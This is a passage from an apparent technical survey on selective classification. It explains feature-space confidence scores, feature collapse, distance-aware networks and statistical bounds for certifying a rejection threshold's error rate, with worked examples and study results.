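$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -r_k(x)$$

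where $r_k(x)$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example of any class. The nearest-neighbour density estimate is proportional to $1/r_k^d$ for $d$ features, so both give the same ranking. Using the distance avoids having to raise a number to the power of 512.

Scaling the vectors to unit length makes the score depend only on their direction. Two vectors at an angle of 60 degrees are 1 apart after scaling, whatever their original lengths, and no two are more than 2 apart. An input whose feature vector points in the usual direction for a cat but is ten times as long gets the same score as an ordinary cat.

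### An input can be close to the training data and still be misclassified

Both the Mahalanobis score and the nearest-neighbour score measure familiarity. In the earlier example of two normal classes on a line, with means of −1 and +1, inputs at 0 and 2 get the same Mahalanobis score because each is one standard deviation from the nearest mean. However, the best classifier has a 50% chance of being wrong at 0 and a 1.8% chance at 2.

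This can turn out badly in a real application. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) studied identifying molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. Their network predicts the molecule's substructures from the spectrum, then ranks up to 256 candidate molecules from chemical databases by how well they match the prediction. An ensemble of five such networks ranked the correct molecule first only 13% of the time, so a good rejection rule would be very useful.

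For these first choices, ranking spectra by the probability of the top candidate gave a normalised AURC of 0.366, where 0 is a perfect ranking of the errors and 1 is a random one. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.985 and Mahalanobis distance 0.977, barely better than rejecting spectra at random. Preferring spectra with fewer candidates scored 0.548.

Jürgens and colleagues explain that the features serve to predict the molecule and needn't reflect how difficult the ranking is. A familiar spectrum is still hard to identify if the database contains several molecules with nearly the same structure, and the distance to the training spectra contains no information about the database. Image classifiers don't have this problem because they choose from the same labels every time. The researchers also made sure that every test molecule differed substantially from the training molecules, which may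 have made distance less informative than in everyday use.

### Modelling right and wrong predictions separately

Heng and Soh also use distances, but they use them to estimate the density of correct predictions and the density of wrong ones separately, because the best score is the ratio of the first to the second. They run the labelled training examples through the network and group the features by whether the network's prediction was right.

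For the nearest-neighbour version, let $u$ be the distance from a new input to its $k$-th nearest correctly classified example and $v$ the distance to its $k$-th nearest wrongly classified one. The score is

$$s_{\Delta\text{-KNN}}(x) = \ln v - \ln u$$

Suppose that $k = 1$ and two inputs have the following distances:

| Input | Nearest correct example | Nearest wrong example | Plain nearest-neighbour distance | Difference score |
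|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.39 |
| B | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 1.39 |

Plain nearest-neighbour distance ranks A as safer because A is closer to a training example, even though the network misclassified that example. The difference score ranks B as safer, since the network correctly classified every example near B.

The score follows from the nearest-neighbour density estimates. If there are $N_c$ correct and $N_w$ wrong examples, $d$ features, and $V$ is the volume of a ball with radius 1, then

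$$\hat p_c = \frac{k}{N_c V u^d}, \qquad \hat p_w = \frac{k}{N_w V v^d}, \qquad \frac{\hat p_c}{\hat p_w} = \frac{N_w}{N_c}\left(\frac{v}{u}\right)^{d}$$

The logarithm of the ratio is $d(\ln v - \ln u)$ plus a constant, so the difference score gives the same ranking.

The estimated ratio doesn't give a reliable probability, though. Multiplying it by $N_c/N_w$, the odds of a correct prediction in the training set, gives estimated odds of $(v/u)^d$. With two features, the odds that B's label is right would be 16 to 1. With 512 features they would be about $10^{308}$ to 1, and even a 1% difference between the two distances would give odds of 163 to 1. The user therefore has to set the threshold as a value of the score, not as a probability.

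In practice, Heng and Soh average each logarithm over the $k$ nearest examples, which worked slightly better, and recommend a $k$ between 25 and 50. With enough data, averaging lowers both logarithms by the same constant, $1/d$, so their difference doesn't change.

The Mahalanobis version, $\Delta$-MDS, fits class means and a covariance shared across classes to the correctly classified examples, and does the same separately for the wrongly classified ones. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest "wrong" mean minus the squared distance to the nearest "correct" mean. In the example on the line, with unlimited data and the best classifier, the correctly classified examples have means of ±1.29 and a variance of 0.63, while the wrongly classified ones have means of ±0.53 and a variance of 0.20.

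| Input | Probability that the label is wrong | Mahalanobis score | $\Delta$-MDS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 0.018 | −1 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 0.000006 | −25 | 115 |

The $\Delta$-MDS score ranks the three inputs in the order that Chow's rule requires, while plain Mahalanobis distance ranks the safest input last. But $\Delta$-MDS gives its highest score to the input farthest from the training data, so it would not help with the faulty instrument in the earlier example.

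Far from all the means, the score rises if the wrong predictions have a smaller variance than the correct ones, as they do here, and falls if they have a larger one. A user who wants to reject novel inputs with this score should test it first.

### What the optimality theorems assume

Heng and Soh prove that both difference scores are optimal under certain assumptions. They say these assumptions are meant to clarify the theory and need not hold in practice, but checking how far real networks are from meeting them would still be useful.

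The theorem for $\Delta$-MDS assumes that the features of correct predictions follow one normal distribution and those of wrong predictions another. With several classes, each group is a mixture of normal distributions, and using only the nearest mean is an approximation. Normality is also harder to defend once the examples are split into correct and wrong predictions. In the example on the line, each class as a whole is normal, but its wrongly classified members are just the tail beyond 0, which is cut off abruptly there. Even so, the score misranks only inputs within about 0.35 of 0, so it can evidently work despite some violations of the assumption.

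The theorem for $\Delta$-KNN holds for densities of any shape, as long as both are continuous and stay above some positive level. But it requires unlimited data, and the number of neighbours $k$ must grow without limit while it shrinks to zero as a share of both the correct and the wrong examples.

A network that fits its training set almost perfectly leaves very few misclassified examples. If it classifies 99.9% of 50,000 training images correctly, 50 errors remain, or about five per class with ten classes. With $k = 25$, the nearest errors to any new input are half of all the errors, so the estimate is hardly local. For $\Delta$-MDS, the 50 examples can vary in at most 40 independent directions after subtracting the ten class means, so the 512 by 512 covariance matrix has no inverse. At 99.99% accuracy there are only five errors, and $\Delta$-KNN can't find 25 neighbours among them.

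One could use held-out examples instead. If a network gets 5% of 10,000 held-out images wrong, those 500 errors are probably more like the ones it will make on new inputs than its training errors are. The few training images that a well-fitted network still gets wrong may include many with incorrect labels.

Experiments can also test a prediction of the theorems. If a difference score were optimal for the learned features, no other score computed from those features, including the logit gap, could do better, apart from sampling noise. For a standard ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, however, the logit gap did better, with a normalised AURC of 0.20 compared with 0.39 for $\Delta$-MDS and 0.49 for $\Delta$-KNN. The two difference scores were therefore clearly not optimal, although they were much better than plain Mahalanobis distance (0.75) and nearest-neighbour distance (1.08).

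Heng and Soh also add a multiple of the logit gap to a difference score, and this combination generally did best in their tests. Their proof that the sum is optimal assumes the densities have a special product form. If both scores were optimal, they would rank inputs identically, and adding them would not change the ranking. The improvement therefore suggests that each score contains information the other lacks.

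### Dividing feature space into regions

Partition rules fail on raw images because most cells are empty. *Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations* (Schmaltz and Rasooly, 2022) avoids this by grouping inputs by two facts about their neighbours rather than by their position in feature space.

Their method first approximates the network by a weighted vote of the 25 training examples with the nearest features. It then counts how many consecutive neighbours, starting from the nearest, have the label predicted for the new input and were themselves classified correctly. This count, $q$, runs from 0 to 25. The method also measures the distance from the new input to the nearest training example. The new input's region consists of held-out examples with the same $q$ and a similar distance. Because examples are matched on only these two quantities, a region can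 hold many of them regardless of how many features the network has.

They tested the method on text and on proteins, where the network labels each amino acid as part of a helix, part of a strand or neither. On the held-out protein data, the approximated network was right 76% of the time. Its accuracy was 57% on examples with $q = 0$ and 96% on examples with $q = 25$, and each of these groups contained a little under a quarter of the examples.

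Distance mattered much less when the neighbours agreed. With $q = 25$, accuracy was 96% in the half of the data closer to the training examples and 94% in the other half. Regardless of agreement, accuracy was 82% in the closer half and 70% in the other. This larger gap arises partly because full agreement was less than half as common far from the training data.

The method first discards some inputs. For each remaining input, it calculates the share of correct predictions in the region twice, counting the new prediction once as right and once as wrong. It answers only if the lower share is at least 90%. In a region with 99 examples, 92 of them correct, the shares are 93% and 92%, so it answers. In a region with only eight examples, all correct, the lower share is 8/9, or 89%, so it abstains. In an empty region the lower share is 0, so it always abstains, unlike the grid and tree methods that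 assign empty regions a label by default.

On one of the protein test sets, this rule answered 24% of cases with 96% accuracy, compared with 77% at full coverage. When it judged the sentiment of texts from a different domain than the training data, it answered 29% of cases with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% at full coverage. Because the method treats each region separately, its accuracy estimates stay correct if the regions become more or less common, but not if the accuracy within a region changes.

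### Answering where all slowly varying classifiers agree

*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) applies an agreement rule to learned features. The inputs form a fixed pool, and only a few of them can be labelled. A frozen network supplies the features, and a new last layer, or head, is trained on the features of the labelled inputs.

The margin of class $c$ is its logit minus the largest logit of any other class, so the predicted class is the one with a positive margin. The rule assumes that a margin can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance in feature space. For a linear head, one can calculate a valid $L$ for each class from the largest difference between its weights and those of any other class. The version space contains every head that meets this limit and gives each labelled example $i$ a margin of at least $m_i$ for its own label.

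These conditions limit the margins at any other input $x$. Let $d_i$ be the distance from $x$ to labelled example $i$. A nearby example of class $c$ keeps the margin of $c$ from being too low. A nearby example of another class keeps it from being too high, because when one class wins by $m_i$, every other class loses by at least $m_i$:

$$\text{lower}_c(x) = \max_{i:\,y_i = c}\,(m_i - L d_i), \qquad \text{upper}_c(x) = \min_{i:\,y_i \neq c}\,(-m_i + L d_i)$$

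If the upper bound for a class is negative, no head in the version space can predict that class. The classifier answers when only one class is left.

Suppose $L = 4$ and the labelled examples are one cat and one dog, both with $m_i = 2$. Input P is at distance 0.3 from the cat and 1.1 from the dog. Input Q is at distance 0.7 from the cat and 0.9 from the dog.

| Class | P, lower bound | P, upper bound | Q, lower bound | Q, upper bound |
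|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Dog | −2.4 | −0.8 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| Horse | none | −0.8 | none | 0.8 |

At P, the bounds rule out "dog" and "horse", so the classifier answers "cat". It can rule out "horse" without any labelled horses because P is close to the cat. At Q, all three classes remain possible, so the classifier abstains. A second test can accept an input if the lower bound for one class is above the upper bounds for all the others.

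When all classes share the same $L$, the classifier answers if the input lies within $m_i/L$ (0.5 here) of some labelled example. It is then a nearest-neighbour rule with a distance limit set by the margins. El-Yaniv and Wiener's agreement rule can label an input far from all the data because it considers only linear boundaries. Khosravani's version space also contains heads with curved boundaries, so a labelled example does not constrain how those heads label distant inputs.

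Khosravani used the test images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN as pools, representing each image by 512 features from a network already trained on the training images. The table shows the largest share of each pool on which the rule could give an answer. At each step, "Greedy" labels the image that has the most uncovered images within a fixed distance, and "Farthest-first" labels the image farthest from all those already chosen.

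| Share of pool labelled | CIFAR-10, greedy | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, farthest-first | SVHN, greedy | SVHN, random | SVHN, farthest-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80% | 51% | 14% | 78% | 68% | 34% |
| 1% | 83% | 69% | 21% | 72% | 63% | 40% |
| 2% | 81% | 75% | 30% | 68% | 78% | 57% |
| 5% | 85% | 85% | 42% | 61% | 84% | 58% |

With greedy selection, 50 labelled images were enough to determine the labels of about 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. This was possible only because the network had already grouped similar images together. Farthest-first selection did much worse, probably because it tends to pick unusual images with few others nearby.

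Coverage on SVHN fell from 78% to 61% as the greedy method labelled more images. Under an ordinary agreement rule, extra labels can only shrink the version space, so they never reduce coverage. Here, extra labels also change the trained head, which changes the margins and the value of $L$, so each set of labels produces a different version space.

The certificate guarantees that the heads in the version space agree, but not that they are correct. If a photograph of a fox lands 0.3 from the labelled cat, every head classifies it as a cat. The true labels may also change more abruptly in feature space than $L$ allows, since $L$ comes from the trained head and not from the data. Khosravani notes that agreement implies correctness only under further assumptions, such as that the classes are separated in feature space. In the experiments, the rule's selective risk was competitive with that of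 softmax thresholds, and often lower, up to the highest coverage the rule could reach. In several cases, softmax thresholds could also answer inputs that the certificate had to reject.

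## What can learned features lose that a rejection rule needs?

If two inputs have the same feature vector, every feature-space rule gives them the same score, however it measures distance or density. They also have the same logits, so maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the logit gap can't separate them. If a network maps a picture of a house number to the features of a typical frog, no rule based on those features can reject the house number and accept the frog. The harm depends on which inputs the network merges.

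### Features can preserve the labels and lose the novelty

Chow's rule uses only the label probabilities. If inputs with the same features always have the same label probabilities, then $p(y \mid \phi(x)) = p(y \mid x)$, and the rule makes the same decisions from the features as from the full input. Such features can leave out everything else about an image without affecting ambiguity rejection.

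Merging inputs with different label probabilities can raise the expected loss. Suppose two equally common inputs share a feature vector, and "cat" has a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other, with "dog" making up the rest. A classifier that can tell them apart answers both, with an expected loss of 0.1. From the features alone, each label has a probability of 0.5, so if abstaining has a loss of 0.2, the best choice is to abstain. Because such merging also makes the network's label predictions worse, training discourages it.

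Training does not penalize a network for discarding information that would identify unusual inputs. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two independent standard normal coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The label is the sign of $x_1$, occasionally flipped by noise. The best classifier uses only $x_1$, so a network can drop $x_2$ without losing accuracy. If it does, its features are the same for inputs at (1, 1000) and (1, 0), although the first input's $x_2$ is 1,000 standard deviations from the mean.

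Suppose noise flips 5% of labels, abstaining incurs a loss of 0.2, and 1% of inputs come from a fault that sets $x_2$ to about 1,000 without affecting the distribution of $x_1$. Any answer to a faulty input is wrong. A rule that uses both coordinates rejects the faulty inputs and answers the rest, for an expected loss of $0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.0515$. For a rule that uses only $x_1$, every input has the same 1% chance of being faulty, so the best it can do is answer them all, for an expected loss of 0.0595. Even with unlimited data, no score computed from $x_1$ can detect the fault with an AUROC above 0.5.

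The combined rule for ambiguity and outliers depends on the ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$. In feature space, this ratio is the average of the original ratio over all familiar inputs with the same features. Here the original ratio is extremely large where $x_2$ is near 1,000 and nearly zero elsewhere, but it averages to 1 at every value of $x_1$. Dropping a coordinate can change the ratio because it is irreversible, unlike the changes of coordinates that Le Lan and Dinh used against density thresholds, which leave the ratio intact.

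In van Amersfoort's example, whether the classifier *should* reject (1, 1000) depends on what the coordinates measure. An extreme value of $x_2$ matters if both coordinates are medical measurements, as van Amersfoort and colleagues point out. If $x_2$ is the surface temperature of a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it, and abstaining would withhold an answer that is 95% likely to be correct. The training data could be identical in both cases, so someone has to decide which kinds of novelty matter.

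### Feature collapse and neural collapse

Van Amersfoort and colleagues use the term feature collapse for when a model maps unfamiliar inputs to the features of familiar ones. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) explain that a classifier can discard much of its input because a few shortcuts may be enough to predict the training labels. Features built on those shortcuts may not change when the input distribution does.

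Neural collapse is a pattern in the features of the training examples themselves. It appears when training continues long after the network has learned to classify those examples correctly. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, describe four parts of the pattern:

- The features of each class draw together towards the class mean.
- The class means become equally far apart.
- The weights of the last layer line up with the class means.
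- The predicted label becomes that of the nearest class mean.

Complete collapse takes prolonged training, but networks often show the tendency earlier.

A fully collapsed network with ten classes maps its training set to ten points. It can classify every training example correctly, but the features contain no information about an example except its label. Information about ambiguity is lost too, so a blurred digit labeled 1 has the same features as a clear 1, even though it might have been a 7. New inputs need not collapse completely, so their features may retain some of this information.

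Training that makes classes tighter could make outliers either easier or harder to detect. Suppose the features lie on a line, a class has a standard deviation of 1, and a typical outlier is 3 units from the class mean. Further training halves the standard deviation to 0.5. If the outlier stays put, it is 6 standard deviations from the mean instead of 3. If training also pulls the outlier in to 0.9 units, it is only 1.8 standard deviations away. Accuracy on familiar inputs can be the same in both cases, so a developer who checks only accuracy won't notice the difference.

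### Training features to preserve distance

One family of remedies tries to keep distances between features in proportion to distances between inputs:

$$L_1\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x-x'\|, \qquad 0 < L_1 \le L_2$$

A map that satisfies both sides is called bi-Lipschitz. The right-hand side prevents small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features. The left-hand side prevents feature collapse by requiring different inputs to have different features. With $L_1 = 0.1$, the features of (1, 0) and (1, 1000) must be at least 100 apart.

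Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, gives each class a centre $e_c$ and a weight matrix $W_c$. Its score for class $c$ is

$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W_c\,\phi(x) - e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $n$ is the length of $e_c$ and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. Like the deep-RBF network, DUQ predicts the closest class and rejects inputs that are far from every centre, so it needs unfamiliar inputs to land far away. To encourage this, it adds a penalty during training:

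$$\lambda\left(\Big\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\Big\|^2 - 1\right)^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how fast the summed score changes as the input changes. The two-sided penalty applies whether the score changes too quickly or too slowly. A one-sided penalty on fast changes would not prevent collapse, because a constant function would satisfy it. On a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, DUQ trained with the two-sided penalty was confident only near the data. The one-sided version did significantly worse.

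However, the penalty controls only the length of one gradient. In the two-coordinate example, a score equal to $x_1$ ignores $x_2$ but incurs no penalty, because its gradient (1, 0) has length 1. For a CIFAR image, the penalty fixes the slope of the summed score in one direction and does not constrain the other 3,071. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that collapse still seems mathematically possible and call their explanation of the penalty speculative. They support the penalty with experiments, reporting that DUQ matched or beat ensembles of separately trained networks at detecting outliers on difficult pairs such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

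DUQ has been hard to scale up. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports a failure to train a reasonable ResNet-50 with DUQ on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. It attributes the failure to the gradient penalty, and DUQ worked after the penalty was replaced and the settings were carefully tuned. Postels and colleagues also failed to train DUQ on CIFAR-100, but they blamed the class centres, which become noisy when there are many classes with few examples each.

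Spectral normalisation is a cheaper way to aim for the two-sided inequality. It limits how much each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. It works with residual networks, in which each block adds a correction $r(x)$ to its input. If $r$ multiplies distances by at most $a$, where $a < 1$, the triangle inequality gives

$$(1-a)\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|x + r(x) - x' - r(x')\| \;\le\; (1+a)\,\|x-x'\|$$

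With $a = 0.5$, a block can at most halve a distance or increase it by half. After eight blocks, as in a ResNet-18, the distance is between about 0.004 and 26 times the original. Two pairs of images with the same pixel distance could therefore have feature distances that differ by a factor of up to 6,561. Different images can't have identical features under these limits, but their features can still be almost identical.

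*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduces the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). SNGP normalises the weights after every training step and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose predictions become more uncertain as the features move away from those of the training examples. A follow-up paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), argues that distance from the training data and distance from the decision boundary are equally important. SNGP's final prediction reflects both because it depends on the size and uncertainty of the logits.

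Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) keeps the two kinds of evidence separate. *probly* (2026) describes DDU as training a residual network with spectral normalisation and then fitting a normal distribution to the features of each class. Low feature density indicates novelty, and high softmax entropy indicates ambiguity. In the earlier example of two classes on a line, entropy would flag the input at 0, and density would flag the input at 6. Separate thresholds on the two scores perform worse than the optimal combined rule.

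### What the inequality cannot ensure

A network that turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features can't satisfy the left-hand side of the inequality for every possible image, because any continuous map to fewer dimensions gives some different inputs the same output. Around a typical image, there are at least 2,560 independent directions in which a tiny change to the pixels leaves the features practically unchanged. The inequality might still hold among ordinary photographs if they have a low intrinsic dimension, but a rejection rule needs it to hold for outliers, which may differ from ordinary photographs in the very directions that barely affect the features. Residual networks usually contain layers that shrink the image, so *probly* calls DDU's feature map only "approximately bi-Lipschitz".

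The inequality also ties the features to pixel distance, so two pictures of the same cat against different backgrounds have to stay some distance apart in feature space. If $L_2/L_1 = 2$, the ratio of any two feature distances is within a factor of 2 of the ratio of the pixel distances. In the example with 3,072 independent coordinates, the farthest of 50,000 training points was only about 10% farther away than the nearest, so features with this bound could make it at most 2.2 times as far away. A small $L_2/L_1$ would therefore bring back much of the dimension problem that learned features should solve, but a large one permits near-collapse.

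Van Amersfoort and colleagues recognise a related conflict with accuracy, because features that respond to every change in the input also respond to irrelevant ones. They suggest designing the network to be insensitive to changes known to be irrelevant. Convolutional layers, for example, process an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

### Do these methods identify wrong predictions?

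Most early tests of DUQ, SNGP and DDU measured how well they detected outliers. Postels and colleagues tested whether the scores could also separate right predictions from wrong ones as images became less like the training data. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested them on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. In another test, networks labelled every pixel of street scenes from a driving simulator under changing light and weather. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions, averaged over five runs.

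| Score | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Simulated streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not train | did not train |
| DDU, feature density | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |
| MIR, feature density | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.744 |

DDU's density was far worse than softmax entropy in all three tests, and worse than chance on the simulated streets. Postels and colleagues attribute this to the features containing much information unrelated to whether a prediction is right, and they advise against relying purely on distance or density in feature space for this purpose. The comparison leaves out DDU's own softmax entropy, which is meant to catch ambiguous inputs, so it tests feature density rather than the complete method.

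SNGP did best among the single-network methods in the table. Postels and colleagues conclude that it consistently beat softmax entropy, although the two were practically equal on the simulated streets. They also note that SNGP computes its uncertainty from its predictions, whereas the density methods don't use the predicted label probabilities.

MIR tries to prevent feature collapse by training a second network to reconstruct the input from the features, which forces them to retain details that the labels don't require. In the two-coordinate example, the features would have to include $x_2$. MIR doesn't rely on pixel distance between pairs of inputs, but its density still ranked errors no better than softmax entropy overall.

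Stronger protection against collapse doesn't consistently improve the scores, which suggests that collapse may not be the main problem. Postels and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and tested them on rotated ones. Stronger regularisation correlated with a better ranking of errors for MIR (0.76) but a worse one for DUQ (−0.83). They suspect that methods based on the two-sided inequality suffer because pixel distance means little for images. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, repeats their warning that results depend on the architecture and training choices, and adds that these methods, unlike an ensemble, can't represent several competing explanations of the data.

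### Do tight classes help or hurt?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether tightly clustered classes help detect outliers. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without centre loss, which penalises the distance between an example's features and its class centre. Centre loss raised the ratio of between-class to within-class distance from 2.5 to 7.5. The outliers were images of house numbers, photographs from 50 CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to CIFAR-10, and random noise.

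| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 classes | AUROC, noise | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With centre loss | 93.4% | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.937 |
| Without centre loss | 93.1% | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

In the table's single training runs, centre loss slightly improved accuracy and made outliers harder to detect, as one would expect if tightening the classes also pulled outliers in. When Ray repeated the version with centre loss five times, its average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. The difference of 0.012 between the two versions is only about 1.4 times that standard deviation. The single run without centre loss beat all five runs with it, so the effect may well be real, but the version without it also needs repeating.

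The cause is uncertain too. Ray's score comes from a small network that combines Mahalanobis distance, similarity to the class means and softmax entropy, and the experiment doesn't show which of these signals centre loss damaged. Ray suggests that centre loss squeezes the space between classes or makes the covariance matrix unreliable, but tests neither explanation. The small network was also trained with other house numbers and noise images as examples of outliers. The paper wrongly states that leaving out the house numbers lowered the average AUROC, which rose from 0.9366 to 0.9377.

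Kim and Yoon use tight classes as a source of evidence. Under complete neural collapse, a familiar input has a squared distance of 0 to its own class mean and the same value $K^2$ to each of the other $C-1$ means. The variance of these squared distances across the classes is

$$\frac{(C-1)K^4}{C^2}$$

For ten classes and $K = 1$, the variance is 0.09. An outlier equally far from all ten means has a variance of 0. The MahaVar method therefore scales the feature vectors to unit length and adds a multiple of this variance to the usual Mahalanobis score.

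Kim and Yoon tested adding the variance on standard benchmarks, with several sets of outliers for each network. On ImageNet, averaged over three networks and five outlier sets, it raised the AUROC from 0.878 to 0.886. The share of outliers accepted at a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images fell from 47.4% to 44.7%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.838. On CIFAR-10, it rose by only 0.003, and the AUROC for detecting house numbers fell from 0.902 to 0.852. Kim and Yoon chose the weight on the variance using validation outliers, which a user may not have.

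The gains also depended on whether the features had enough dimensions for the class means to be equally spaced, which for a thousand classes is at least 999. AUROC rose by 0.012 for the two networks with 2,048 and 1,024 features, but by only 0.003 for the one with 768.

These results don't directly contradict Ray's. Kim and Yoon compared scores on already trained networks and did not test whether tightening the classes would help. Their theory also allows for the harm Ray found. It guarantees lower variance for outliers whose features have little in common with any class mean, but an outlier that lands exactly on a class mean has the same variance as a familiar input. Both studies are therefore consistent with the idea that tight classes help only if outliers stay outside them.

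Little in either study applies to rejecting errors on familiar inputs. Kim and Yoon assume that every familiar input is closer to its own class mean than to any other, so a nearest-mean classifier would never misclassify one. A misclassified photograph close to the wrong class mean would have the small Mahalanobis distance and high variance expected of a true member of that class, so MahaVar would accept it.

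Losing information can even improve a practical score. For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, scaling every feature vector to unit length discards its original length, yet it raised the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance from 0.665 to 0.871. A rule that assumes normally distributed features can benefit in this way if the discarded part fits that assumption badly, although the best possible rule can't benefit from less information.

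### Do 512 features escape the dimension problem?

A space with 512 or 1,024 dimensions is still far too large for density estimates that assume only smoothness. Learned features can avoid this problem if they vary mainly in a few directions. In early experiments, Ray found that a single direction accounted for 54.9% of the variance in the features. For normally distributed features, the squared distance between two inputs would then have a standard deviation of at least 78% of its mean, compared with 6% if all 512 directions varied equally. Distances between such features would not become nearly equal. (The share of variance is only a rough guide to intrinsic dimension, because a curved surface with few dimensions can spread over many directions.)

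Plain distance would then mostly reflect that one direction, and a novelty in a direction with little variance would hardly affect it. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by giving every direction equal weight, but this brings back the noise from all 512 directions. Suppose the features of a class are normally distributed and a threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The table shows how far an input must shift in one direction for the threshold to catch it half the time.

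| Number of features | Shift needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 512 | 7.4 |
| 1,024 | 8.7 |
| 3,072 | 11.4 |

Going from 3,072 pixel values to 512 features helps, but much less than going to ten. Keeping only the directions in which the class means differ, of which there are at most nine for ten classes, would make the familiar data easier to model, but it would also remove part of what sets outliers apart. Kim and Yoon measured the share of each feature vector that lies in the directions spanned by the class means. On average, this share was higher for familiar inputs than for outliers in all 22 combinations of network and data that had at least as many features as classes.

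A rule can instead use features from earlier layers, which contain information that the network later discards. When Ray used features from an early stage as well as the last one, the average AUROC rose from 0.927 to 0.937, with most of the gain on house numbers and noise. This again compares single runs, and the difference is about the size of the variation between runs, but it agrees with the improvement that Lee and colleagues found when they combined several layers. Early layers also have more of the irrelevant variation that later layers remove, so the rule has to learn how much weight to give each layer, often from examples of the outliers it is supposed to detect.

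## How can a rejection threshold guarantee an error rate?

Every confidence score, from softmax probability to distance in feature space, needs a threshold. Developers usually choose it using a calibration set of labelled examples held out from training. With a suitable statistical test, they can guarantee, at a chosen level of confidence, that the selective risk stays below a limit such as 5%. The amount of data required for the test does not depend on the dimension of the inputs.

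### Why the number of coordinates stops mattering

Once the classifier and the score are fixed, only two things matter about each calibration example: its score and whether the prediction was right. At a fixed threshold, the accepted examples behave like tosses of a biased coin, with the selective risk as the probability of an error. The number of accepted examples needed to estimate that risk does not depend on how many coordinates the inputs have. A partition rule needed 185 examples in every cell to measure label frequencies to within 0.1, but here the whole accepted region counts as one cell. The guarantee therefore covers only the average error rate over that region.

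A poor score lowers coverage without making the guarantee invalid. Suppose a classifier makes 7% errors and its score is a random number. The selective risk is then 7% at every threshold, so a valid test will usually fail to certify a 5% limit, and the classifier will then abstain on every input. In *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), 250 calibration images were enough to certify a 5% limit with softmax entropy but not with a simple feature distance.

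The classifier and the score have to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels. If the network has trained on the calibration examples, it will make unusually few errors on them, and the test will certify error limits that the network exceeds on new inputs.

### Bounding the error rate

Choosing the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate on the calibration set below a limit does not guarantee that the error rate on new data will also be below it. Zhou and Wang (2026) tested this method in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, using simulations with 200 calibration examples and a 5% limit. The error rate on new data exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were overall. The method fails because it tends to select thresholds where the calibration set happened to contain few errors.

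The Clopper–Pearson bound allows for this kind of luck at a single fixed threshold. If $k$ of $n$ accepted examples are wrong, the upper bound $b$ on the selective risk is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate is $b$. At any higher error rate, the probability of seeing so few errors would be below $\delta$. The bound therefore falls below the true rate with probability at most $\delta$, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence.

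With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = \delta$. Certifying a 5% error rate at 95% confidence then takes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

or 59 accepted examples. The more conservative Hoeffding's inequality would require 600. In one of Zhou and Wang's simulations, with errors on 10% of inputs and a 10% limit, the Clopper–Pearson bound certified an average coverage of 54.5% while Hoeffding's inequality certified nothing.

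### Correcting for the number of rules tried

Testing many thresholds raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds tested. With 300 thresholds, each test has a probability of at most 0.05/300 of giving a false certificate, so the probability that any of them does is at most 0.05. This raises the minimum number of accepted examples from 59 to 170.

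| Errors among the accepted examples | Accepted examples needed to certify 5%, one rule | With 300 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 170 |
| 1 | 93 | 219 |
| 2 | 124 | 262 |

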